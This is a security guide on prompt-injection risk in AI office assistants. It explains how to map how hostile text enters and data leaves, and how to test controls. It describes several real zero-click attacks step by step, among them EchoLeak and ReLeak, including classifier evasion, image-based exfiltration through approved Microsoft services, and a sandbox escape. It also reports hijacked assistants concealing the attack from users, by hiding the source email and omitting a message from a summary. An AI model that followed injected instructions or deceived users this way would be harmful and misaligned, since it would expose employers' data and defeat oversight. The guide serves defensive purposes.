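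3. **Ask test questions from ordinary accounts.** Administrators can open too much for their own results to be informative. Use a recent hire, a contractor and someone who has changed departments twice, since people often keep old permissions when they move. Ask in everyday words about things their jobs don't entitle them to know, such as what team leaders earn, whether redundancies are planned or which customers are threatening to sue. For each answer, note the files it cites and the permission that opened them. A freshly created test account will understate the problem, because it has never opened a company-wide link and so has none of those files in its personal index. Real accounts give better results, with their owners' consent. Agree beforehand who may see the answers. The test may turn up genuine salaries, and Microsoft stores both the question and the reply in the user's Copilot history.

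4. **Search directly for salaries, credentials and legal files.** The assistant may miss a file that a differently worded question would have found, so a clean set of answers proves little. Run ordinary keyword searches from the same accounts, then scan the sites with a tool that recognizes sensitive content. At the IRS, the old scanning tool did not survive the move to SharePoint Online, and TIGTA found that site administrators had to review files by hand on sites averaging about 5,000 files each. A complete map of the company's data can wait. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data*, reports that only 34 percent of organizations know where all their data resides, according to a survey by Thales, another seller of data security. Three well-chosen searches can start the same afternoon.

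5. **Repair in order of harm.** Start with credentials, because a password in an open file can unlock systems that the assistant itself cannot reach. Closing the file is not enough. Change the password as well, since anyone in the company may have read it. Next come files that would do serious damage and are open to many people, such as payroll data, merger papers and legal advice. Ke and Minasyan recommend putting interim protection on high-risk sites before correcting their permissions, which takes longer. Look for the shared cause: removing one group from a site may close 3,000 files at once.

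6. **Have the right people review access.** Site owners usually know who needs a file better than the security team does, and Microsoft's tools can send them a review request. First check that the owner is still the right person. TIGTA found 686 IRS sites without the two administrators that the agency's rules require, and on 9 of the 20 sampled sites at least one administrator came from a different business unit. An owner who doesn't know the team may simply approve the existing list.

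7. **Repeat the same questions from the same accounts.** Count the files open to everyone again and compare the number with the first report. If an answer still cites the payroll file after someone has tightened the site, look for a folder with broken inheritance, a second copy, or an agent running on somebody else's account.

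## Tracing how hostile text gets in and how data gets out

An audit of reachable data shows how much an attacker could take by hijacking an employee's request, but not whether an outsider can get text to the assistant or whether the assistant can send data back. A theft needs both, so the security lead has to trace whole paths, from where an outsider's text enters to where the outsider can collect the data.

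### Drawing the paths

One line in a spreadsheet is enough for a path, provided it records five things:

1. where the text enters, and who can write there
2. what causes the assistant to read it
3. whose permissions the assistant is using at that moment
4. how data can leave
5. where the data arrives, and who can see it there

Suppose a firm's recruiters receive CVs by email, and one recruiter asks the assistant to compare this week's applicants. The line would read: "CV attached to an applicant's email; recruiter asks for a comparison; everything the recruiter can open; picture in the answer; web server outside the firm." If the assistant can also send interview invitations, a second line begins the same way and ends in the applicant's inbox. Beside each line, the organization should record which control should block that path and whether the vendor or the organization operates it. If nobody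 can name one, the organization should treat the path as open, since it then meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

A grid with entry points down the side and exits along the top helps a team catch combinations that nobody thought of. Six common entry points and five common exits give 30 possible paths, and a team can usually rule out many of them in an afternoon. If the assistant cannot run code, for instance, the team can cross out the whole column for that exit. A new feature can matter more than it seems to, because a new exit adds a path from every entry point. A sixth exit would raise the total from 30 to 36. The grid doesn't show which paths are far more dangerous than others, but it helps make sure that somebody has looked at each one.

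### Where hostile text enters

Email is the widest entry point because any stranger can send it. A calendar invitation works in much the same way, since its description field can hold several paragraphs. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security Bypasses Google Gemini Defenses via Calendar Invites* (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security sent an invitation with hostile text in this field. The text reached the model when the victim asked Gemini about their schedule.

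Shared documents are a third entry point. An outsider who shares a file with an employee, or a supplier who uploads a report to a joint folder, puts text where an employee's assistant may find it. One document can affect more people than one email, because everyone with access may retrieve it. More generally, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) write in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned item of stored content can compromise every user whose application retrieves it.

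Chat channels that a whole workspace can read carry a similar risk. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that a message in a public Slack channel could lead the chat suite's assistant, Slack AI, to put data from a private channel into a link for the victim to click. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, so "outsider" on the drawing should include guests, contractors and anyone who might be using a stolen login.

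Web pages become an entry point once the assistant can search the web or summarize a page. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* describes CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Microsoft Copilot that Varonis found in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed on 18 August 2026. Through these flaws, a web page could plant instructions in the assistant's stored memory, where they survived into later sessions. The drawing needs a note wherever an assistant keeps a memory, because the theft may happen weeks after the hostile text gets in.

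The sixth entry point is a link that carries a prompt. Some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so that clicking the link opens the assistant with the question already running. An attacker can deliver such a link through any channel the victim uses, including a private messaging app that the organization does not monitor. (Malicious add-ons, such as the one in PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, are a further entry point, and checking suppliers is the way to deal with them.)

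Outsiders' text is easy to miss once it has moved. A customer types a complaint into a web form, the form creates a record in the customer database, and an employee pastes the complaint into a weekly report. An employee owns the report and its permissions are internal, but one paragraph in it came from a stranger. Whoever maps the paths should check who wrote the text, because the file's owner and location may not show this. The text may also be hard to see. Brodt and colleagues describe instructions that attackers write in a colour close to the page's background or encode in images or sound.

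### Where data can leave

Most of the published attacks rely on the fact that a web address can include extra text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site can see the full address in the server's log. If an assistant puts a customer's name into an address and some software then requests that address, the name has left the organization, even if no page or picture exists there.

| Exit | How the data leaves | What the user has to do |
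|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the picture from an address that contains the data | Nothing |
| Link in an answer | The browser opens an address that contains the data | Click |
| File the assistant creates | Other software processes the file and requests an address stored in it | Possibly nothing |
| Code the assistant runs | The program sends the data to an outside server | Nothing, if the program can reach the network |
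| Message or invitation the assistant sends | The recipient reads the data in the text | Nothing, unless the product asks for approval |

Data can leave through any place an outsider can read, not just a web server, such as a folder shared with a supplier or a chat channel with guests. In the Miggo attack, Gemini wrote the victim's private calendar data into the description of a new calendar event, where the attacker could read it. A filter that looks for outside links or pictures would have missed this, because the data moved between two parts of Google's own suite.

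This is also why the fifth item on each line, who can see the data where it arrives, should have its own column. Saving a summary looks the same in the product's menu whether the assistant uses a private folder or the joint folder that the supplier's report came from, but only saving to the joint folder creates a way for data to leave the organization.

### EchoLeak: one email through six stages

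EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented path of this kind. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), researchers at Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Itay Ravia, who led the research group, wrote in Aim Labs' own account that the attacker only had to send one email, from any address, and then wait.

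As a first safeguard, Microsoft runs classifiers, programs trained to recognize injected instructions and stop them before they reach the model. The researchers got past the classifier by phrasing their message as ordinary business instructions to the person receiving it. According to Ravia, injections can vary so much in topic, tone and language that a classifier would need far more real examples than anyone has collected.

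Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. The victim would eventually ask a work question, and the researchers had written the email to match a wide range of such questions. The permission check let the email through. Reddy and Gujral attribute the failure at this stage to the lack of separation between a stranger's email and internal documents.

In the third stage, the model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive details from the rest of its context. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The attack could take anything in the context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched for the conversation, but not everything the employee could open.

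The attacker now had to get the data past two safeguards. The first was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognized one common way of writing a link but missed another with the same effect. At this point, an attacker could have stolen data from a victim who clicked such a link.

To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot produce an image, which a browser loads automatically. The second safeguard, the page's content security policy, lists the sites from which the browser may load material, and the attacker's server was not among them. But the list did include several Microsoft services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch material from an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint,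 but it required the victim to accept an invitation first.

The last safeguard was the list of sources that Copilot shows with an answer, which might have led a careful employee to the strange email. But the email contained an instruction that kept it off the list. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

EchoLeak shows a limit to layered defence. Several layers should make an attack less likely, because the attacker needs a gap in every one, but the researchers could study the layers separately, find a gap in each and exploit them all in one message. Customers could not have added a layer of their own. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour would have prevented the attack, except, presumably, withholding Copilot altogether. The vendor operated every control on the attack path, and the customer influenced only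 how much data could travel along it.

Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, whereas Reddy and Gujral treat earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical. Willison's view fits the history better, because Slack AI had a flaw the year before that let attackers steal data if a user clicked a link. EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click.

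### ReLeak: the same entry and three exits

On 3 December 2026, eighteen months after EchoLeak, the same research group, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). All three began as EchoLeak had, with an email that nobody needed to open and an employee's ordinary question to Copilot, but they differed in how the data left. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of them.

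In one attack, Copilot put confidential data into an image's address, the employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. The list of approved sites again failed as a safeguard. Ravia's 2025 account of EchoLeak reproduces that list, and Bing is already on it. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but a different approved service could still pass data to an attacker.

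Another attack used files. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in the employee's storage. The researchers had it save a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers requested the link while processing the stored file in the background, so the employee did not have to open the document. Antipov's (2026) Russian-language report, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), gives the delay as one to eight minutes after the end of the conversation. A filter on what Copilot displays would have missed the leak, because the data left through a file, from Microsoft's own servers, after the chat ended.

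The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs small programs to do calculations or build charts. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves it, but the researchers got past the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Agents that employees build with Microsoft's tools can also use the code interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that they had the same flaw.

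Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, says that each ability Copilot gained became a new way for data to leave. That is accurate for two of the three attacks, which relied on creating files and running code. Neither ability played a part in EchoLeak, and each gave the researchers a way to get data out that the earlier defences did not cover. The Bing attack instead reused EchoLeak's method, an automatically loaded image, but routed it through another Microsoft service. A path can therefore open when the vendor adds an ability, or when a fix blocks one detour but leaves others that work on the same principle.

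Sending email may be the clearest example of a new ability that could let data out. Reddy and Gujral observe that Copilot could not send email on its own at the time of EchoLeak, so the attack needed an elaborate route through links, images and Teams. An agent that can send email gives an attacker a much shorter route. When a vendor announces that an assistant can now book a room, post to a channel or update a customer record, the security lead should ask who outside the organization can see the result.

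ReLeak also suggests that it is safer to leave an exit on the drawing when the vendor says it is closed, and to label it "closed by vendor, according to its documentation", with the date. Before September 2026, a careful administrator who had read Microsoft's documentation would have crossed out code execution, because the documentation ruled out network traffic. An exit that the organization has closed itself, for example by disabling a feature, can have a different mark, because the organization can check that it is closed.

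#### Dates and severity

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw (CVE-2026-78501) on 17 September, the generated files flaw (CVE-2026-124132) on 11 November and the Bing image flaw (CVE-2026-124115) on 15 November. All three fixes were server-side, so customers had nothing to install.

Only the code interpreter flaw has a public severity score. Antipov reports 8.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), raised from an initial 7.4. Faisal says Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical". CVSS classes 8.6 as "High" and reserves "Critical" for scores of 9.0 and above, but Microsoft also assigns its own severity labels, which need not match. When the research appeared, the catalogue entries for the other two flaws were still placeholders, and Antipov could not confirm their scores.

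### Other entries, and another vendor

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), which Varonis published in June, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began with a link instead of an email. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a prompt, and Copilot treated the prompt as an instruction. Anti-phishing tools mostly judge a link by the site it leads to, and that check would not flag a link to Microsoft.

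Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, but the output safeguard ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested an image in the unfinished answer, and Bing, an approved site, then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, but within about two months Cato reported another attack that used Bing in a similar way.

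SearchLeak could also reach more data than EchoLeak, which took what Copilot had gathered for the employee's own question. In SearchLeak, the attacker's prompt started a new search, so the attacker could choose what to look for in any mail, meetings and files the victim had permission to open. Taler mentions one-time security codes as a possible target, since many services send them by email and some put them in the subject line. Such a code might let an attacker into an account outside the suite.

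Sources report different severity ratings for SearchLeak. Taler writes that Microsoft gave it a maximum severity of critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click. Both may be correct, as one is a label and the other a CVSS score. Buyers who compare vendors by the severity of their past flaws should check that the ratings use the same scale. The click requirement deserves some weight because a suspicious employee can stop the attack by not clicking, but the attacker needs only one click on a genuine Microsoft address.

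GeminiJack, a vulnerability Noma Security found in Google's Gemini Enterprise, shows that the problem extends beyond Microsoft. Gemini Enterprise is a platform for company-wide AI agents that can search Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other parts of Workspace. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* lists an email, a calendar invitation and a shared document as possible entry points. In Noma's example, an attacker shares a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When any employee later asks Gemini Enterprise about budgets, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions in it. The employee receives a proper answer and sees nothing wrong.

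The data left by a route that Microsoft's customers would recognize. According to SC Media, the hostile instructions told Gemini to run a search the attacker had chosen and add the results to the address of an image on the attacker's site. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that Google had addressed the flaw.

The two vendors wrote their software separately, but the attacks followed nearly the same path. Outside text entered the system, an employee made an ordinary request, the assistant searched with that employee's permissions, and an image carried the data out. The likely cause is a design both products share, in which the model receives retrieved text and instructions together and its answer appears on a page that can load images. Noma called GeminiJack an architectural weakness. An organization that changed vendors would probably face a similar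 attack path, although the details of each control would differ.

### How long the paths stayed open

The dates in these accounts make it possible to work out how long each path remained usable after its discovery.

| Flaw | Found or reported | Fixed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| GeminiJack | May or June 2025 | Late 2025 | About 6 months |
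| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak, generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, Bing image | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

The date Noma reported GeminiJack is uncertain because SecurityWeek gives May and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* gives June. ReLeak has ranges because Cato reported the flaws on several dates, and the published accounts do not match each date to a flaw.

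These intervals are minimums, since every flaw existed for some time before anyone reported it. During each interval, the researchers and the vendor knew about the path but customers did not. The secrecy is justified because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But a drawing made in September 2026 from public information would have missed an open path through generated files. An organization can still mark every exit protected only by the vendor's controls and assume that some of those exits are open at any given time.

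### What the published cases can support

Brodt and colleagues looked for a pattern in 36 studies and incidents involving AI products in real use. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets instructions into the model's context, overcomes its safety training, finds out what the application can reach, makes the instructions persist, sends further instructions, spreads to other users or systems, and finally does the damage. An attack can skip or merge stages.

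According to the study's abstract, at least 21 of the documented attacks passed through four or more stages, but its introduction gives the number as 15. The study also finds that early attacks typically involved three stages and recent ones as many as five. Later research fits this pattern. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) showed that a malicious document could break out of Copilot's sandbox and let an attacker send the victim's assistant one prompt after another in real time.

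The stages are useful for drawing paths because they highlight the steps between entry and exit, such as a stored memory or a message from one employee's agent to another's. The numbers are much weaker evidence because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and an attack that passes through five stages is more likely to become prominent than one that fails at the first. Such a collection can prove that long attacks are possible but not what share of attacks are long. Even the apparent growth over three years might partly reflect what researchers find worth publishing. The collection also includes consumer products such as ChatGPT and Google Assistant, so it is not a sample of office suites.

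The individual cases are similarly limited because researchers choose widely used products and publish attacks that work, not failed attempts. Microsoft 365 Copilot's popularity helps explain why it appears so often. A suite with no published flaws may be well built, or it may have attracted less attention. Aim, Cato, Varonis and Noma also sell security products, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own. The platform vendors fixed the flaws, and Google confirmed Noma's findings, so there is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Buyers can reasonably be more sceptical of the security companies' predictions about how common such attacks will become.

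An attack is also usually easier to demonstrate than to use for theft. Researchers tend to attack accounts they control, and they can retry until the attack works. A criminal needs the employee to ask a suitable question, the search to return the right message and the model to follow it, which models do only some of the time. Press coverage can blur this distinction. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but Cato, which did the research, knew of no real attacks or affected customers when it published. Ravia likewise reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers.

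These statements are only partly reassuring, because some of the slow work that once held attackers back can now be done faster. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to find the weaknesses in ReLeak. Under the researchers' direction, the agents wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Criminals can do the same, and they have no reason to tell the vendor what they find.

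Thefts along these paths would also be hard for a victim to notice. EchoLeak kept the hostile email out of the list of sources, and the employee's browser contacted only a Microsoft service, as it routinely does. In the ReLeak attack through generated files, the request came from Microsoft's servers after the conversation had ended, so it would not have passed through the organization's own network equipment. To detect this attack, a customer would need either Microsoft's records of those servers' requests or a copy of the generated file with the link still in it.

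## Checking which security controls still hold

Most organizations had mail filters, data-protection rules and audit logs long before their software suite added an AI assistant. They chose these controls to stop employees from opening dangerous files or sending confidential ones to the wrong person. When an attack runs through the assistant, some of these controls still work, some work only in certain applications, and others have nothing to detect. Organizations can find out which still work by testing them one at a time.

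Most of the tests need no attack text. A tester puts an invented fact in one place, such as "Project Heron moves to Leeds in May", then asks the assistant about Project Heron from an ordinary employee's account. If the answer mentions Leeds, the control that should have stopped the text failed. The tester should record the date, the application, the licence and, where the product shows it, the model, because a change in any of them can change the result.

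### Mail filtering

A mail filter checks messages for malware, dangerous links and forged senders. These checks are enough only if a message without any of these can do little harm. The EchoLeak message read like ordinary business instructions, so nothing in it would have triggered a conventional filter.

A team can test the filter by emailing the invented fact from an outside account and asking the assistant about it. The fact will probably appear in the answer, since the product is designed to summarize mail. The test is more informative when the team repeats it with a control switched on.

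Microsoft now offers a control that stops Copilot from processing mail from external or untrusted domains, according to the notice reproduced in itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. The notice lists a preview starting in June 2026 and general availability in early 2027. In August, Asböck's (2026) *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* confirmed that administrators could use the control and that it was off by default.

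The control addresses the widest entry point, but it makes the assistant less useful to anyone whose work comes from outside the organization. A sales team would lose summaries of its customers' mail, while a payroll team might hardly notice. The control also doesn't block hostile text in a web page, or in a complaint that an employee has already pasted into an internal report.

New rules can be slow to take effect. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, encountered this delay while testing the outside-mail control. A test that fails on the first afternoon may show only that the rule hasn't started working. The team should repeat the test after a few days and assume in the meantime that the control offers no protection.

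### Network allow-lists

An allow-list names the sites that a browser or company network may contact, on the assumption that those sites will not pass data to anyone else. The suite vendor's own domains have to be on the list for the suite to work. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ReLeak image attack all sent data out through a Microsoft service. Microsoft has fixed all three flaws, but customers still have to trust its domains.

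The team can test whether the direct route is closed by putting a picture on a web server it owns, asking the assistant to display it, and reading the server's log. If the log shows a request from the employee's network, neither the assistant's page nor the company's allow-list blocked it. If the request came from the vendor's addresses, something in the vendor's cloud fetched the picture, so the request never passed through the company's firewall.

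An empty log suggests only that the direct route is blocked. The published attacks used indirect routes that this test would have missed, and a customer is unlikely to find such routes without a specialist. Allow-lists remain useful against ordinary malware and careless leaks, but a security lead should not count them as protection against a hijacked assistant.

### DLP and sensitivity labels

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive data and block people or software from sharing or processing it. Many depend on sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" attached to a file or message. In Microsoft Purview, an organization can write a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a given label.

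Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, points out that such a DLP rule does not change who can open a file. An analyst who can open the board papers can still open them, but Copilot should decline to summarize them. A tenant on an E3 licence, which is cheaper than E5, needs an add-on to run the rule, even if the organization pays for Copilot.

The rule works only if somebody has labelled the material and the rule covers the application in use. Neither is certain, and Microsoft has extended the coverage piece by piece. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that coverage of Office files in all storage locations would begin only in April. For mail, Microsoft set a cut-off date when it introduced the feature in 2025. Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across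 several applications, came later still. Microsoft (2026) listed DLP for Cowork as in development in September, and Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) described a further control in December that did not yet exist.

| Content | Coverage by a Copilot DLP rule |
|---|---|
| Labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files on an employee's own device | Rollout from mid-April 2026 |
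| Labelled mail sent before 1 January 2025 | Not covered when the feature launched |
| Files without a label | A rule based on labels has nothing to match |
| Files that an employee drags into a prompt | The block does not reach them, according to Bertram |
| Labelled sources used by Cowork | General availability planned for October 2026 |
| Unlabelled files and mail that Purview has classified as sensitive, used by Cowork | Planned for January 2027 |

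Even when the rule blocks a file, Copilot may cite it, and a title such as "Site closures, March" can reveal what the rule was meant to protect.

Organizations sometimes rely on other label settings without knowing their limits. One setting stops Copilot from using a labelled file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook but still lets it use the file in Teams and Copilot Chat. A label that encrypts the file and withholds the right to extract its text is stronger, because it prevents Copilot from summarizing the file in any application. It also prevents employees from copying from the file, so it suits a few highly sensitive files but is impractical for a whole department.

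Bertram's test compares Copilot's answers before and after a DLP rule takes effect. The tester places a labelled file and an unlabelled one on a site outside normal use, asks about both, switches on the rule, waits for it to take effect, and asks again in the same words. The first answer is needed because Copilot can omit a file that its search missed, even when no rule blocks it. If the rule does block a file, the user should also see the standard message that Microsoft now shows when a DLP rule restricts content. The tester should then repeat the question in each application that staff use, try an upload, and read the citations.

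If an agent creates files, testers should also check the labels on those files. According to Microsoft, content that Cowork creates in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook inherits the highest-priority label among its sources, although the user can override it. Microsoft's page does not mention Excel in that passage, so the test should include a spreadsheet.

### The confidential-mail fault of early 2026

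A DLP rule can also fail when the customer has configured it correctly. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, and attributed it to a "code issue". *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that the error let Copilot pick up labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders do not appear to have been affected.

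Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to complete it by the 24th. Customers therefore spent at least 20 days with a rule that looked active but did not fully work. The fault may have existed for longer, because Microsoft had not said whether it came from a recent change or had always been in the code. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, Microsoft had not disclosed how many organizations the fault affected.

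Microsoft told the BBC that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails the user had written, and that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide, according to a report carried by GMX. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said its access controls had "remained intact" but acknowledged that Copilot had not behaved as designed. Notice of the bug appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. The NHS said that the contents of any processed emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed, according to the BBC report reprinted by Ada Derana.

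Copilot showed employees their own mail, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that it showed them a colleague's. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent mail presumably includes whole threads, so other people's words may have been included, but the employee had already received those. Some of the coverage still made the fault sound like a breach. TechRepublic wrote that labels and rules had all been in place and "none of it mattered", which overstates a fault confined to two folders.

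Microsoft's defence is also incomplete. The permissions held, but customers had written the DLP rules because permissions were not enough. They wanted to keep certain text away from the model altogether, and the model received it. A hijacked request could then have sent that text outside the organization, as it could with anything else Copilot retrieves. There is no report that this happened.

The fault was also hard to notice. A Microsoft 365 for IT Pros writer who covers these products professionally had an affected tenant but learned of the problem from a reader's comment. By then the fix had arrived. The writer sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot acknowledged that a message existed but did not disclose its contents.

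Running that test in January would have taken about five minutes and exposed the fault. Inspecting the rule in the admin console would not have helped, because the rule itself was correct. An organization could keep one labelled message in every mail folder and one labelled file of each common type in each storage location, then ask the assistant about all of them once a week.

### Access reviews

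In an access review, a manager or site owner confirms who should have access to a site, usually once or twice a year. Organizations tolerate many errors in these reviews because unused access seems harmless. Bertram describes an analyst who can read a library of board papers because somebody added a project group three years earlier. A reviewer who recognizes the group's name might well approve it again. That approval matters more once an assistant searches the library on the analyst's behalf.

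Reviewers also tend to look at lists of people and groups, which don't show what a search could return. An agent that runs on its maker's credentials may not be on those lists, because the connected system identifies it as the maker.

The audit of reachable data finds bad permissions. The organization can plant a mistake to test whether its review process would have found them. Before the next review, it can give a large and plainly irrelevant group access to a folder of invented salary figures. If the site owner approves this access, the organization knows that its reviews confirm existing lists without examining them. Reviewers may answer more carefully next time if the organization tells them that the assistant will search everything on the site for everyone on the list.

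### User training

Security training teaches employees to recognize suspicious messages and not click on them, but a zero-click attack such as EchoLeak requires the victim only to ask the assistant a normal work question.

In the Gray Swan contest, judges checked whether the model took a harmful action and usually also whether its final answer hid the attack. The results give some idea of how often an employee would have anything to notice. Dziemian and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its final answer hid the attack in roughly half of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the answer hid the attack in about a quarter of the cases where the model took the harmful action. The headline success rates count only attacks that met all the criteria, so they understate how often models took harmful actions. When the answer did not hide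 the attack, an attentive user might have seen a clue, although not necessarily in time to prevent the damage. Most agents also keep a record of each step, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to check effectively.

Training is still useful because SearchLeak required a user to click, and some products ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The usual simulated phishing email is a poor test of how employees handle either situation. A better exercise is to show employees ten screenshots of assistant answers, a few with a problem such as a missing source or a link nobody asked for, and count how many they report. Another is to give them a batch of agent-drafted messages to approve, including one addressed to an outsider. If most people approve the whole batch, the organization should not rely on approval as a safeguard.

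### Audit logs

Investigators depend on audit logs to find out what happened, and they assume that an action without an entry did not take place. More than once, however, AI assistants have taken actions that the logs did not record.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving a log entry to show it had read the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this depended on how the user phrased the request, so an employee could cause it deliberately or by accident. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

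Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a flaw, and said it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported that a retest after the fix found the files listed properly in the audit records. But the fix cannot restore entries that were never written, so if an organization used Copilot before mid-August 2025, a missing entry from that period does not prove that nobody read a file.

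Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft was not recording four kinds of change to an agent: its sign-in requirement, its conversation logging, whom it was shared with, and the publication of a new version. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. Microsoft had fixed the logging of all four by October. In November, Datadog found that two were again not being logged reliably, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

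Other limits are part of the design. When Copilot reads a file, the log records an interaction with Copilot rather than an ordinary file access, so an alert that counts ordinary file accesses will miss it. According to Microsoft's Copilot Studio documentation, some channels are excluded from logging. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, but CoSnitch was fixed about eight months after it was discovered. By the time customers learn of a flaw like that from the announcement, the earliest relevant records may have expired.

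An organization can test a log by performing a known set of actions and looking for each one. Testers can ask the assistant about a file in several wordings, from several applications, and note the times. They can also change the settings of a test agent and question an agent that does not require sign-in. They should then wait a day, as Datadog did, before comparing the log with their notes. The test is worth repeating every few months, since Datadog found that logging that worked in October had become unreliable by November.

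### Injection classifiers

Customers can test the vendor's own controls only from outside. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past Microsoft's injection classifiers, but these two pieces of research don't show how many cruder attempts the classifiers stop, and customers can't switch the classifiers off to compare.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Vanderbilt University published in October, offers the best recent comparison of defences, although it tested agents that work through a computer's command line rather than assistants built into enterprise platforms. It compared defences on a set of attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 58.2 percent across five models. Two publicly available classifiers, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, reduced this only to about 44 percent. Adding explicit warnings about injected instructions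 to the model's own instructions reduced it to 14.3 percent.

The classifiers tested were built to judge the safety of conversations. Microsoft's are designed to detect injections, so they may do better. The result still shows that buyers should ask what a "guardrail" was trained to detect. The warnings were much more effective, but one attack in seven still succeeded. They also made one model considerably better at its legitimate tasks and another worse.

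### The model's own resistance

If a hostile instruction gets past the classifier, the model may still ignore it. In the Gray Swan contest, which the UK AI Security Institute co-sponsored, attackers succeeded in 0.5 to 8.5 percent of attempts, depending on the model. Across the 41 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts against agents that call tools, for example to sort mail or handle orders, 3.1 percent against agents that operate a screen, and 2.5 percent against coding agents. A suite assistant most resembles the tool-calling agents, which had the highest rate. In one tool-calling scenario, a spoofed marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

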